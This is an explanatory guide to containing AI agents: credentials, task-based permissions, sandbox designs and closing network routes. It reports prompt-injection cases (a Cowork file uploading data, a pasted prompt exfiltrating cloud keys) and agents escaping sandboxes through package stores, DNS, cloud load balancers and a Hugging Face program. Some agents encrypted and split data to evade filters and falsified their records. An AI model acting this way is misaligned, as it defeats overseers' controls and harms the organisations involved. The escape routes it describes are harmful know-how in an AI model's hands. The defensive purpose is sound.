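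Giving an agent an employee's password is often the quickest way to get it working. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this as increasingly common. The logs then attribute the agent's actions to the employee, and the company cannot cut off the agent without locking out the employee. Sharing one credential among many agents causes similar problems, as OpenAI found with its package store.

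The usual remedy is to give each agent its own identity and keys, and to link that identity to the person or system the agent works for. An investigator can then tell which agent acted and on whose behalf, and an administrator can revoke one agent's access without affecting the others.

An agent's credentials can be stolen even if it has its own identity. Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. Fixed keys for online services are often worse, because they tend to give access to everything the service offers and stay valid for months. NIST notes that people leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. An agent looking for a way to finish its task may find a forgotten key, so an organisation should remove old credentials from anywhere its agents can read, including credentials it never issued to an agent.

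Two measures make a stolen token less useful. The token can expire when the session or job ends, so a stolen copy soon stops working. It can also require proof that whoever presents it holds a matching private key, so a thief who has only the token can't use it. Neither measure restrains the agent during its session, and an agent can do a lot even in a fifteen-minute session, so the token should also permit only the actions the task needs.

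The most valuable secrets should stay outside the sandbox. A program outside it can hold the real password and add it to requests that pass a check, so the agent can use the service without having the password. Claude Cowork similarly keeps the user's credentials in the computer's password store and gives the virtual machine that runs the agent's code a session token with reduced rights. The token can be revoked without affecting the user's login. Keeping a secret outside the sandbox prevents the agent from leaking it, but the agent can still misuse the service through the requests it is allowed to make.

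Some proposals go further and check the agent itself. *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, proposes tying each short-lived identity to a signature of the agent's current code and model, and verifying it at every critical operation. This would detect tampering with the agent's code or model, but not prompt injection, which changes neither.

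### When the request comes from the user

Anthropic's phishing exercise shows that it matters a great deal where a credential is stored. A pasted prompt led Claude Code to send out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic's defences within the model look for actions that depart from what the user wants, so they had nothing unusual to detect when the request came from the user.

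All 25 attempts used the same prompt, so the result shows that this attack worked reliably, but not how often Claude generally obeys harmful instructions from its users.

The agent ran on the employee's machine and could read the employee's files, including the one that held the cloud keys. A separate identity would have made little difference while the agent could still read that file. If the agent had held only a short-lived token for its task, the thief would have obtained something much less useful.

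After the exercise, staff discussed the working prompt in Anthropic's internal chat, and somebody pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat. Anthropic then added a distinctive string to the thread to detect any agent that picked up the prompt. An owner listing what an agent can read might easily overlook a channel where security staff discuss attacks.

### Permissions that follow the task

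Companies usually manage access through roles. Everyone in accounts payable, for example, gets the permissions that the department's work might require and keeps them until they change jobs. This works well enough for people, whose jobs are fairly stable. Agents may exist for only a few minutes and may serve many users at once. If an agent's role has to cover everything that any of its users might ask for, each user can do things through the agent that only other users are permitted to do.

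The Five Eyes agencies give the example of an agent that installs software updates and can write almost anywhere on the company's devices. Somebody outside the IT department asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. A check based only on the agent's role would allow the deletion, because the role permits deleting files. A check based also on the requester, the task and the files involved would have allowed the patch and blocked the deletion.

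To make such a check, a policy service outside the agent receives each request along with the agent's identity, the user it is acting for, the task and the resource. It then allows or refuses that single request. The agencies recommend checking every request this way because an approval cached at start-up may no longer be appropriate an hour later. NIST points to existing standards that make the decisions more precise. One of them, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a token cover a single payment to a single supplier, where an older token might cover payments in general.

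How much this adds depends on where the context comes from. For the invoice agent, the amount, supplier and purchase order are already in the company's records, so a simple rule can compare them without consulting a model. For an agent asked to "sort out the Henderson account", someone still has to work out what the task permits, and turning such instructions into rules is an unsolved problem. Organisations can reduce the problem by giving agents structured tasks where possible.

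Permissions on separate documents can also be insufficient, because a user may be entitled to see each document but not the conclusion that an agent draws by combining them. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the open questions about agent access.

### NIST's unfinished guidance

That paper, which NIST published in February 2026, is mainly a request for advice on how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment, how an agent should prove its authority to act for someone else, and how to link its actions to a human's approval. It proposes testing existing identity standards on agents inside companies, initially excluding agents from untrusted outside sources. NIST plans to produce a practice guide with example systems built in its laboratories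 from commercial products.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. NIST's August post drew on them, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October. In September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) describes recommendations on how agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens.

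The practice guide is still far from publication. In mid-November the NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, was still inviting comments ahead of a draft project description, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"). The US government itself has no unified system across agencies for establishing an agent's identity, according to Doug Cossa, an official quoted in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

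NIST says standards already exist for giving agents their own identities and short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens, so organisations have little reason to wait for the guide before doing this. How to adapt permissions as a task changes, and how to pass authority from one agent to another, are much less settled.

### Agents that delegate to other agents

An agent can hand part of its work to another agent, which may belong to someone else. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report prepared for the Australian government, sorts such systems by who can govern them. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations share an environment and agree on its rules, but none can change the others' agents. In open environments, agents interact through public infrastructure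 with no central authority.

The invoice agent could end up in any of these situations. If it passes invoices to the company's own fraud-checking agent, the company can set both agents' permissions. If it settles queries with a supplier's agent on a shared platform, the company can restrict only its own agent and has to rely on the platform's rules for the rest. If it deals with unknown agents on the open internet, the company controls little beyond what its own agent may accept, disclose and pay. The inventory should therefore record whose agents each agent deals with, because the owner can lose controls it was relying on when an agent starts dealing with a new counterparty. Even authority over every agent does not guarantee containment, as the case of OpenAI's message board shows, where OpenAI governed all the agents.

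When an agent delegates a subtask within one organisation, it should pass on only the access that subtask needs. The Five Eyes agencies would bar agents from changing their own privileges, and would require every delegation to have an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom. Without such rules, an agent could get around its own restrictions by creating a helper agent with permissions it lacks.

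The information that subagents return also needs limits. Anthropic describes using a subagent to read untrusted material and return only structured facts, which keeps the raw text away from the main agent. This backfires if the main agent trusts the subagent's reports more than it would trust a web page, because injected instructions gain credibility when the subagent passes them on. A safer rule is to trust a report no more than the least reliable material behind it.

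### Connectors that change and memories that persist

Agents reach outside services through connectors, many of which use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools and data to models. Engineers can inspect a connector installed on the company's own machines and keep it at the version they inspected. A remote connector runs on someone else's server, and its operator can change what it does after the company has approved it. Anthropic keeps reviewing the connectors in its own directory and advises trying any others on fake data first. Because a connector can still change between reviews, each one should also have its own narrow credential, which limits it to the access it already had if it becomes malicious.

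A connector can also behave exactly as approved and still deliver an attack. One that fetches files from a code-sharing site may pass every malware check and then load a stranger's file containing hidden instructions. Skills, which are add-on packages that describe how to do a task, carry a related risk. Pirch and colleagues report that marketplaces offer more than a million of them for OpenClaw and similar assistants, and that the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious ones in February 2026. Reviewing a skill's text is not enough because the model chooses which tools to call at run time, so the limits have to apply to the tools themselves.

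Stored memory can keep an attack going after the session in which it began. Anthropic lists several places where this could happen, including a product's memory feature, instruction files, shared folders and the saved state of long-running agents. Each time the agent starts, it reloads any instruction injected into these places. Short-lived credentials offer little protection because the next session loads the old instruction and receives a new token.

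Anthropic expects that classifiers, models trained to flag suspicious content, will need to check an agent's memory when a session starts. Classifiers will miss some attacks, so it is safer to treat memory as one more thing the agent can change and to remove it where the job allows. The invoice agent can probably work without memory, since the company's records already show which invoices it has paid. Agents that need memory should keep earlier versions of it, so that somebody can restore one from before the attack.

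### How much the invoice agent could lose

Suppose the payment system limits the invoice agent to 20 payments an hour of at most £500 each, and somebody notices and stops any misuse within two hours. The most the organisation can lose is 20 payments an hour × £500 × 2 hours, or £20,000, whether the cause is a forged invoice, a model error or a dishonest employee.

| Change to the limits | Calculation | Most the agent can lose |
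|---|---|---|
| None | 20 × £500 × 2 hours | £20,000 |
| 10 payments an hour | 10 × £500 × 2 hours | £10,000 |
| At most £250 a payment | 20 × £250 × 2 hours | £10,000 |
| Stopped within 30 minutes | 20 × £500 × 0.5 hours | £5,000 |
| Nobody looks overnight | 20 × £500 × 16 hours | £160,000 |
| Added cap of £5,000 a day | The cap applies first | £5,000 in one day |
| Five agents, each with the original limits | 5 × £20,000 | £100,000 |

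Halving any of the three original numbers halves the loss, but each has different drawbacks. A lower hourly limit may delay genuine invoices at the end of the month, and a lower limit per payment sends more invoices to a person. The time limit is the least dependable because software can block the 21st payment but cannot guarantee that anyone is paying attention. A daily cap or a rule against payments outside office hours protects the company at night without relying on anyone to notice.

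Delaying payments can prevent more losses than any of these measures. If the bank holds every payment for four hours and the company can cancel it during that time, misuse that someone catches within two hours costs nothing. Suppliers are paid slightly later, which few would mind.

The calculation holds only if the payment system enforces the limits, since the agent may not follow a limit written in its instructions. Even then, if the system resets its count on the hour, an agent that starts at 9:59 can make 20 payments before 10:00, 20 more before 11:00 and another 20 before 11:59, for a total of £30,000 within two hours. The limits also cover only money paid out. The agent could send a supplier's confidential prices to a competitor in a single message, and no payment limit would prevent that.

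## Isolating the code an agent runs

The invoice agent's payment limits hold because the payment system checks every request. An agent that writes and runs its own programs needs a similar barrier between those programs and the computer. Without one, a program can do whatever the user who started it can do, which on most laptops includes reading saved passwords and deleting documents.

### From process sandboxes to protected hardware

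Programs open files, start other programs and use the network by making system calls to the operating system's kernel. Isolation methods differ mainly in which kernel handles those calls and what an attacker gains by compromising that kernel.

A process sandbox is the lightest method. The agent's program runs on the computer's ordinary kernel under extra rules, such as a ban on writing outside one folder, and the kernel refuses any call that breaks them. macOS includes a system for this called Seatbelt, and Linux has tools such as bubblewrap and kernel features such as Landlock and seccomp. The program shares its kernel with everything else on the computer (the host) and can often read most of the host's files, so a single kernel flaw or gap in the rules is enough for an escape. But the program starts within milliseconds and works directly on the user's files with the user's own tools.

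A container gives the program its own file system, process list and network settings, usually from a prepared image that is the same every time, but it shares the host's kernel. An agent can escape through a flaw in the kernel or in the software that sets up containers, or through a careless setting that exposes part of the host. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes a setup flaw in runc, which starts many containers. It left open a reference to a host folder, which a crafted container could follow to the host's files. Developers have since patched it. Capable models can find such weaknesses, at least when researchers plant them, as in the benchmark SandboxEscapeBench. Containers suit servers well, but they take longer to start, and the agent can use only the files and tools that someone has put inside.

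Google's gVisor is an ordinary program that does the work of a kernel for a container. It handles the system calls made by the program inside and passes only a limited set of requests to the host's kernel. An attacker then typically needs one flaw in gVisor and another in the host's kernel or the filter in front of it. System calls become slower, and some programs, most often build tools, don't work properly because gVisor does not reproduce every detail of Linux.

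A virtual machine (VM) runs its own complete kernel on simulated hardware. The host's hypervisor divides the real processor and memory among the VMs. An agent that takes full control of a VM's kernel still controls only that VM. To get further, it needs a flaw in the hypervisor or in a simulated device such as a disk or screen. VMs use more memory and take more work to set up, and someone has to choose which files to share with them. The host's security software also cannot monitor what happens inside them.

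Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, passes on a warning from the security firm Trail of Bits that an off-the-shelf VM has too much exposed software to contain an agent as skilled at hacking as GPT 5.6-Cyber, and that even running the VM with a display adds some. The firm had set that model to break out of a VM, which many engineers have treated as the safe choice for hostile code. The tester had suspected that the model would succeed, and wrote that the frequency and manner of its success "removed all doubt". The practical advice is to remove every device and feature that the task doesn't need. The argument against VMs is much weaker for agents that edit documents, which may never try to attack a hypervisor.

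Hardware-protected environments, or confidential VMs, use processor features to keep a VM's memory private even from the host's operating system and hypervisor. Arm, AMD and Intel all have versions. They were originally designed to protect a guest from an untrustworthy host, whereas containment requires protecting the host from the guest. Putting an agent in a confidential VM therefore doesn't contain it much better than an ordinary VM would. The hardware helps when the software that guards the agent also runs in its own confidential VM. The agent then has to defeat the processor's protections, the firmware beneath both VMs or the guard itself.

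Stronger isolation can start faster than weaker isolation. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) gives rough start-up times of 30 milliseconds for bubblewrap and similar tools, 300 for a Docker container without administrator rights, 200 for gVisor and 100 for Firecracker, a stripped-down VM. But Firecracker needs hardware support that is often missing inside rented cloud machines, and it takes more work to connect to a user's files. For many agents, these drawbacks probably matter more than start-up time.

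### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses a different isolation method in each of its three main agent products, depending largely on what users can reasonably judge for themselves.

The chat product, claude.ai, runs code on Anthropic's servers in temporary containers that use gVisor. The risk is to Anthropic and its other customers, so most of the work before launch was conventional server security: network configuration, authentication between internal services, and the software that manages the containers. This setup suits people who want a calculation or a finished file and have no reason to think about sandboxes.

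Claude Code has to work on a programmer's own machine to be useful. At launch, it could read freely but had to ask before writing a file, running a shell command or using the network. Anthropic thought this reasonable because programmers can read shell commands and already install strangers' software several times a week. Users tired of the requests within weeks, so Anthropic added a process sandbox built on Seatbelt or bubblewrap. Inside it, the agent can write only to the project folder and has no network access by default. Permission requests fell by 84%, and Anthropic published the sandbox's code so that outsiders could inspect it.

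This design has two weaknesses. First, the agent can still read many files, which may include credentials, so the network block has to keep their contents from leaving. Second, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, so a persuasive injected instruction or a careless click can get a command run without the sandbox.

Cowork is for office workers, and Anthropic does not expect them to judge a cryptic command that finds and deletes files. The company wanted a boundary that is always on and never depends on the user's approval. Cowork therefore runs the agent's code in a full virtual machine (VM), using the virtualisation software that Apple and Microsoft include in their operating systems. The VM can access only the folder the user has chosen and Claude's own settings folder. Two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the VM's kernel,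 so they would still work if the agent took over the kernel. Anthropic deliberately kept the other four simple.

In the first version, the agent loop also ran inside the VM. No process outside the VM could grant exceptions, which removed one of Claude Code's weaknesses. But whenever the VM failed to start, the product stopped working, including the assistant that might have helped to fix the problem. So Anthropic moved the loop onto the host and left code execution in the VM. It judged the loss of security minimal because the VM still enforces file and network limits on all the code the agent runs.

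That reasoning seems sound as long as the loop only passes messages and never runs the agent's commands on the host. But a program handling untrusted text now runs with the user's access, so a flaw in the harness could do more damage than before. Anthropic also moved locally installed connectors out of the VM, which is probably the bigger concession. It did so because they were hard to audit there and some had to work with databases on the user's machine. These connectors have whatever access the user's account gives them, and administrators have to decide which ones to allow.

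In November 2026 Simon Willison and the research lab Prime Radiant released three sandbox servers that use the same split. The agent stays outside the sandbox and sends its code there to run, which Willison calls the external sandbox pattern. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and other programming agents can use these servers, so a user can choose the sandbox separately from the agent.

### Sandlock: a faster process sandbox

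A programming agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. If it runs 40, each in a new container that takes 300 milliseconds to start, it spends 12 seconds of every minute waiting for containers. Wang and Zheng built Sandlock, a process sandbox for Linux, to cut that delay without giving up detailed control. Sandlock takes about 6 milliseconds to start and run a trivial command, so 40 of them take about a quarter of a second.

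Sandlock fixes some rules before the program starts, such as which folders it may read, and the kernel enforces these directly with almost no overhead. Other rules depend on what the program does, such as which address it tries to contact. For those, the kernel pauses the system call and hands it to a supervisor outside the sandbox. The supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself. If it approved the original request instead, a malicious program could change the address between the check and the connection.

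Sandlock has two other features that are particularly useful for agents. It can hold a program's file changes in a separate layer, which the user can inspect and then keep or discard. It can also split a task into stages with different permissions, so that the stage that reads an untrusted web page has no network access and the stage with network access doesn't receive the page. An injected instruction can't use permissions its stage lacks, but it may still distort the data that stage passes on.

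On one ordinary Linux computer, the database program Redis handled 75,200 write requests a second under Sandlock and 75,500 without it. Under Docker, it reached about 76% of the unprotected speed. Checking each network message added about 35 microseconds to a round trip, which is negligible compared with the time a language model call takes. In all ten tests of allowed and forbidden actions, Sandlock behaved as the rules required.

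Those ten tests show that the rules work when nobody is trying to break them. Sandlock also relies entirely on the host's kernel being secure, and its limits on memory and processes are weaker than a container's against a program that deliberately tries to exhaust the machine. Wang and Zheng themselves recommend small VMs where hostile code from different customers shares a server. Sandlock is a better process sandbox for a laptop, but despite its speed it is not a substitute for a separate kernel.

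### Airlock: a guard in its own protected machine

*Airlock*, by Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues at Imperial College London and Microsoft (2026), is much more pessimistic. It assumes that the agent has already escaped its sandbox and controls the kernel of its VM, and that the host may also be hostile and may be helping the agent.

The agent's VM has no network connection or disk of its own. Every file request and network request goes to a second confidential VM, the Airlock VM, which checks it against the user's policy and carries it out or refuses it. The real credentials exist only in the Airlock VM, and the agent holds fake ones. An attacker who takes over the agent's VM gets neither the real credentials nor the ability to change the policy.

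The Airlock VM also logs its activity to an outside ledger that accepts additions but no changes or deletions. It delays each new secure web connection until the ledger confirms that the connection has been recorded. Even if an agent later broke into the Airlock VM, it could erase the records of at most the last few seconds of other activity. This logging may prove as useful as the isolation, given that OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own records.

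| What the researchers measured | Cost of Airlock |
|---|---|
| Most file operations | At most 14% |
| Small writes forced to disk one at a time | 35% lower throughput |
| Bulk data between the agent and its guard | 51–70% lower throughput |
| Average time for 12 realistic agent tasks | 7% longer (91.4 seconds against 85.7) |
| The same tasks with the outside ledger | A further 4% (95.0 seconds) |

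The tasks slow down so little because the agent spends more than 70% of its time waiting for the model. The 7% is approximate because the agent took a different number of steps from run to run, and tasks that mainly used the disk even came out 4% faster under Airlock. A larger caveat is that no commercial processor yet had the Arm features that Airlock needs, so Abdollahi and colleagues ran it on a development board that imitates them in software. They expect real hardware to be faster. They support their security claims by analysis and have not reported a test in which a capable agent tried to break out.

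Airlock also does not cover the misuse of services that the policy allows. If OpenAI had placed its agents behind Airlock and permitted the package store, the system would have delivered every note on the message board and recorded each one in full.

### Mistakes around a sound sandbox

In Anthropic's products, the standard tools (the hypervisor, gVisor and seccomp) held up, but a custom network filter failed. Before launching code execution in claude.ai, the company had focused its reviews on the newer components around the mature tools.

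That is a sensible priority, though age alone does not make software safe. Abdollahi and colleagues cite earlier research that found flaws in gVisor's network code, and the package store that OpenAI's agents broke through was an established commercial product. Isolation software has probably earned more trust because isolation is its only purpose and attackers have always targeted it.

*Too many privileges inside the sandbox.* *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 popular open-source agents that test other systems for security flaws. It assumed that an attacker controlled the system under test and tried to reach the operator through the agent. The attacker could compromise the operator's machine through ten of the agents. Three of those ten had no sandbox, but the other seven ran in one with the strongest optional protections switched on. Their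 containers held secrets or had access to other parts of the system that their work did not require, so an attacker who got into one container could move on to the next. The attacks failed against the remaining two agents, so the fault lies in the design of particular products, not in containers as such.

*Settings that take effect before the user grants trust.* A software project often comes with its own settings, which may name programs to run automatically. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder, but earlier versions read the project's settings first, so a malicious project could run its own commands before the question appeared. Anthropic received three reports of this kind between mid-2025 and January 2026, and fixed each by delaying the settings until the user had answered. Rashidi found two Claude Code flaws in the US vulnerability database that also take effect before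 the user answers, one of which could leak the user's Anthropic keys. A sandbox that starts when the agent starts work does not protect against code that ran earlier.

*Files that trusted programs run outside the sandbox.* In July 2026 the security firm Pillar Security published a series on sandbox escapes. Miner (2026), in *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran*, explains the central pattern, in which the agent stayed inside the sandbox but wrote a file into the project folder that a trusted program outside later ran. Programmers' tools routinely execute instructions they find in a project, so an agent with permission to write there can often get code to run on the host. Owners can make settings files read-only to the agent and run the project's tests and build tools inside the sandbox. Reviewing the agent's changes before programs outside the sandbox use them also helps,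 if the reviewer knows which files can start programs.

Some products try to contain an agent by checking each command against a list of forbidden or approved commands. Rashidi describes an experiment in which a model searched for ways around 1,709 real lists of forbidden commands. Between 69% and 98.6% of the lists were vulnerable, depending on the kind of bypass. Lists of approved commands can fail too, as one did in the bug-fixing assistant that IBM's researchers attacked. Willison says he doesn't trust them at all, and prefers to assume that a command can do anything its process is allowed to do.

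A smaller error is to check a file's path before following any links in it. A link inside a permitted folder may point to a file outside it, so the software has to follow the link first and then check where it leads. Otherwise the agent can reach the outside file even though the rule about folders is correct.

Most of these faults are in the harness or the settings, and attackers have noticed them. The hacking contest Pwn2Own added a category for coding agents at its 2026 event in Berlin. According to Rashidi, entrants demonstrated flaws in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, even though the rules excluded plain jailbreaks and any attack that required the user to turn permissions off.

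### Whether sandboxing can be enough

After the summer's break-ins, many security engineers argued that AI companies simply needed to build their sandboxes properly. Many alignment researchers replied that no sandbox will hold a sufficiently intelligent agent, and that companies need an agent that doesn't want to leave. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) sympathises with both sides and tries to judge between them.

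He sides with the security engineers on the first point. He thinks OpenAI's containment was so poor that its failure doesn't show whether a good version would have worked. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher whom Willison quotes, went further and thought that a freely available model from 2025 could have managed this kind of escape with the right harness. If Ptacek is right, the incident is weak evidence that clever agents defeat sound sandboxes. The Trail of Bits result is better evidence, because a competent engineer might well have chosen an ordinary VM.

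Green's second argument favours the alignment side. Agents are useful because they can get information, and a company that trains or tests them has to let a lot of it in and out of the sandbox. He compares the sandbox to a prison with perfect walls whose front gate stays open all day for visitors and parcels. The walls force all the traffic through one gate, but safety depends on the guards who check it. There is far too much traffic for people to read, so the guards will have to be models, probably cheaper and less capable than the agent they watch, and anyone who relies on them still has to trust a model.

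An engineer on OpenAI's agent security team, whom Green quotes, adds that thousands of researchers keep changing the training environments, and that each change can undo an assumption the security depended on.

This argument is strong for a company training frontier models but weaker for most other workloads, because the need for a clever guard depends on how varied the traffic is. A simple rule is enough for the invoice agent's payments. Green calls sandboxes "only a very small part of the solution", which seems too pessimistic for an agent with a narrow job.

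Green's third argument is that both camps may be worrying about the wrong kind of agent, because today's models are often too obedient. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent had decided that taking part was clearly unethical, but reversed that decision when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Green imagines the same weakness in personal assistants that read email and shared documents. One hijacked assistant could spread a worm by passing malicious instructions to the next, without breaching any sandbox. Meta's assistant Muse keeps credentials out of the agent's reach and leaves final decisions to a fixed program outside the sandbox. Green considers it well designed but still expects a worm to hit it eventually.

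Green says nobody has yet seen such a worm in the wild, but the gap he describes is real. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) makes a related distinction between sandboxing, which controls whether an agent can reach a resource, and authorisation, which must separately control what the agent may do there. In its example, a gym's booking agent had permissions that limited which service it could call but not whose reservation it could change. Narrow permissions would also limit the damage from a worm, because a hijacked assistant that can only draft messages can't send copies of the worm.

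Researchers can partly measure how much an agent's own inclinations affect containment. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful just outside. Recent models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases. Simple measures, including describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced this by up to 96%. Such a description takes almost no effort to provide, so there is little reason to leave it out. However, the scenarios were designed to be tempting, and even the best result leaves some attempts that the sandbox itself must stop.

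### Choosing by workload

Rashidi found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark, so the choices below rest on judgement rather than measurement. They depend on who wrote the code, whose machine it runs on and how much damage an escape could do.

| Workload | Isolation to start with | What still needs attention |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that only uses business systems, such as the invoice agent | No shell and no code execution | What each permission allows |
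| Short commands on a programmer's own project | Process sandbox with the network off by default | Readable credentials, and files that trusted tools later run |
| Unfamiliar projects, or long unattended work | A disposable VM without the user's credentials | Anything copied back to the user's machine |
| Small computing jobs for many customers on shared servers | Container with its own kernel layer, or a small VM | Separation between customers, and custom software around the sandbox |
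| Office work on a non-technical employee's computer | VM that sees only chosen folders | Connectors that run outside the VM, and backups of the folders |
| Sensitive work on a host whose operator might be hostile | Confidential VMs, with the guard in a separate one | Young software, and trust in the processor and firmware |
| Hacking tests, or training of highly capable models | Stripped-down VMs on dedicated machines, with independent barriers outside them | Every shared service that the agents can reach |

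## Closing network routes and hardening shared services

An agent whose sandbox has no internet connection can still reach the internet through any service that has one. OpenAI's agents did this in July, when they got out through the package store even though the block on direct connections held. OpenAI has since concluded that blocking direct connections is not enough if a workload can reach shared services, cloud infrastructure or private network links that lead outside. Engineers who check only the sandbox's own firewall rules will miss these routes, because each rule seems to allow only a connection to another internal machine.

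### Direct and transitive access

An agent has direct access to a system if its sandbox can open a connection to that system. It has transitive access if it can get one or more other services to pass requests or data on to that system. A sandbox that can reach six services, each of which can reach five other systems, may have transitive access to as many as 30 systems that don't appear in its firewall rules.

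An agent cannot use every path. A package mirror passes requests on by design, whereas a database might do so only if the agent finds a flaw in it or steals an administrator's credential. For an assistant that edits documents, it is probably enough to count a service as a usable path if it relays requests by design or has known flaws. For a model that can find zero-days, it is safer to count every service with an outside connection. OpenAI designed its new research network on the stricter assumption that an attacker may take over any single workload, service or machine.

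To draw the map, an engineer lists everything the sandbox can connect to, then does the same for each service on the list, until every path ends at the internet or at a system with no further connections. The engineer also needs to know whether the agent can make each service contact an address the agent chooses, whether other agents can read what this one writes there, and who can change the service's settings.

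Package mirrors and web caches are the easiest routes to spot. A mirror keeps copies of public software so that sandboxes don't have to contact public registries. If it downloads missing packages on request, it gives sandboxes a transitive route to the internet. Engineers can avoid this by filling the mirror in advance, so that the machine serving the agents needs no outside connection.

DNS translates website names into numerical addresses. When a company's DNS server has no record of a name, it normally forwards the query to an outside server. Both the query and the reply can carry information, so an agent that can look up any name has a slow connection to the internet. In September, a badly configured DNS server let an OpenAI model reach the internet. A safer server answers only for a fixed list of names and never forwards queries for other names.

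Engineers use a cloud provider's control system to create machines, networks and firewall rules. An agent with the right credential can use it to open a new network route instead of having to find an existing one. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents used credentials they had obtained to create load balancers, which accept traffic from the internet and share it among servers. This may have exposed a small part of the company's internal research systems to the outside. OpenAI then blocked the creation of internet-facing load balancers.

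Private links connect two cloud networks without crossing the public internet, but the system at the far end may have its own internet connection. OpenAI's research containers had private links to WebCache, the service that gave some of them access to web pages. OpenAI deleted those links during its response.

### What an allowlist permits

An allowlist of destinations can be less precise than it looks, because a single domain may offer many functions and serve every customer of the company behind it. Anthropic learned this from an outside report about Cowork. Cowork's allowlist included the address of Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use its models and other services, because the product can't work without it. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other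 files in the folder and used the key to upload them to the attacker's account. The network filter allowed the upload because the API's address was on the allowlist.

Anthropic now suggests treating each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", whereas it had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. Allowing a domain also allows every function that an agent can reach there. In this case, allowing the agent to contact Anthropic had also allowed it to upload files to anybody's Anthropic account.

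Anthropic fixed this with a proxy inside Cowork's VM that intercepts traffic to the API and passes only requests carrying the session's own token. The proxy rejects requests that use an attacker's key, even though their destination is correct. It also blocks headers that would make a server fetch something on the VM's behalf, another transitive route. Anthropic put the proxy in the VM because its servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's request. However, an agent that took over the VM's kernel might be able to tamper with the proxy. A proxy on the user's computer but outside the VM could identify Cowork requests equally well and would be harder for the agent to alter.

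Checking the account was enough in that case. Blocking all uploads would also have worked, but it would have disabled any feature that depends on them. Inspecting the content of uploads is much less reliable. During the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's agents encrypted a 16 MB private archive and split it into five parts before uploading it to a public dataset, so a filter for confidential text would not have detected any. Account checks have limits too, and one would have allowed every note on OpenAI's message board because the agents there used the credential that the company had issued to them.

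Agents can also use a permitted site to reach sites that are not on the allowlist. On 26 May, agents with access to WebCache found six Hugging Face user tokens exposed online and used them to write to the site. Hugging Face lets its users host small programs, and an agent set one up there that fetched other web pages. Fifty minutes after the first write, agents were sending a Google search through it. OpenAI has no evidence that this incident was connected to the July intrusion, but it shows that allowing a site that runs its users' programs may amount to allowing the whole web. Permitting only read requests would have prevented the agents from setting up the program, though agents can still send data out by including it in the address they request.

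### OpenAI's rebuilt research network

OpenAI began by blocking all outbound access from the workloads in its research container environment on 20 July. It later removed the package store from that environment, then started to build a more permanent arrangement.

High-risk and untrusted workloads now have separate network restrictions at the sandbox and in the infrastructure of the cluster, the group of machines on which the sandboxes run. An agent that breaks out of its sandbox therefore still faces the cluster's restrictions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) states that a single compromise of a workload or a supporting service should not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network. The July network did not meet this standard at the package store.

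A second layer adds protection only to the extent that it fails independently of the first. Suppose each layer fails on one day in 100. If the failures are unrelated, both layers fail on about one day in 10,000. If half of each layer's failures come from a shared configuration file, both fail on about one day in 200. An agent that keeps trying is quite likely to be running on one of those days.

The agent must also be unable to change the boundaries. OpenAI enforces them with network gateways and independent firewalls, and has added controls to stop workloads or compromised services from changing their own boundaries or creating new routes. In practice, this means keeping any credential that can change the firewall rules outside the network the firewall encloses. OpenAI also checks approved connections for intrusions, data leaving the network and unusual traffic volumes.

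The services that agents can still reach are the hardest part to secure. OpenAI says it is isolating, restricting or replacing them so that none offers a less protected way round the boundary. Removing a service is the surest option. If agents need the service, patching it and switching off unused functions will help, but it also needs limits on where it can connect. For example, a company could use one machine to download packages from public registries and another to serve them to agents, with copies moving only from the first machine to the second. An agent that took over the serving machine would gain no outside connection, but it could still leave notes there for other agents unless each group of agents had its own serving machine.

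### An offline copy of the web

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October 2026, describes an "offline world" where models that will search and browse for customers can practise. According to the Chinese technology site Huxiu's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), OpenAI saves a large number of web pages and builds a search index for them. The model can search and open pages much as it would on the live web, but it uses only the saved material.

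Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*, reports that the ban on live internet access covers all training of OpenAI's most advanced models and will stay until better safeguards are in place. OpenAI's plan before the September DNS failure still allowed live fetching for some research workloads, and the full ban came after the failure.

A fixed store of saved pages needs no outside connection, like a package mirror that engineers fill in advance. It should also be read-only so that agents can't use it to leave each other messages. The pages can still contain injected instructions, but an agent that follows them has fewer places to send data.

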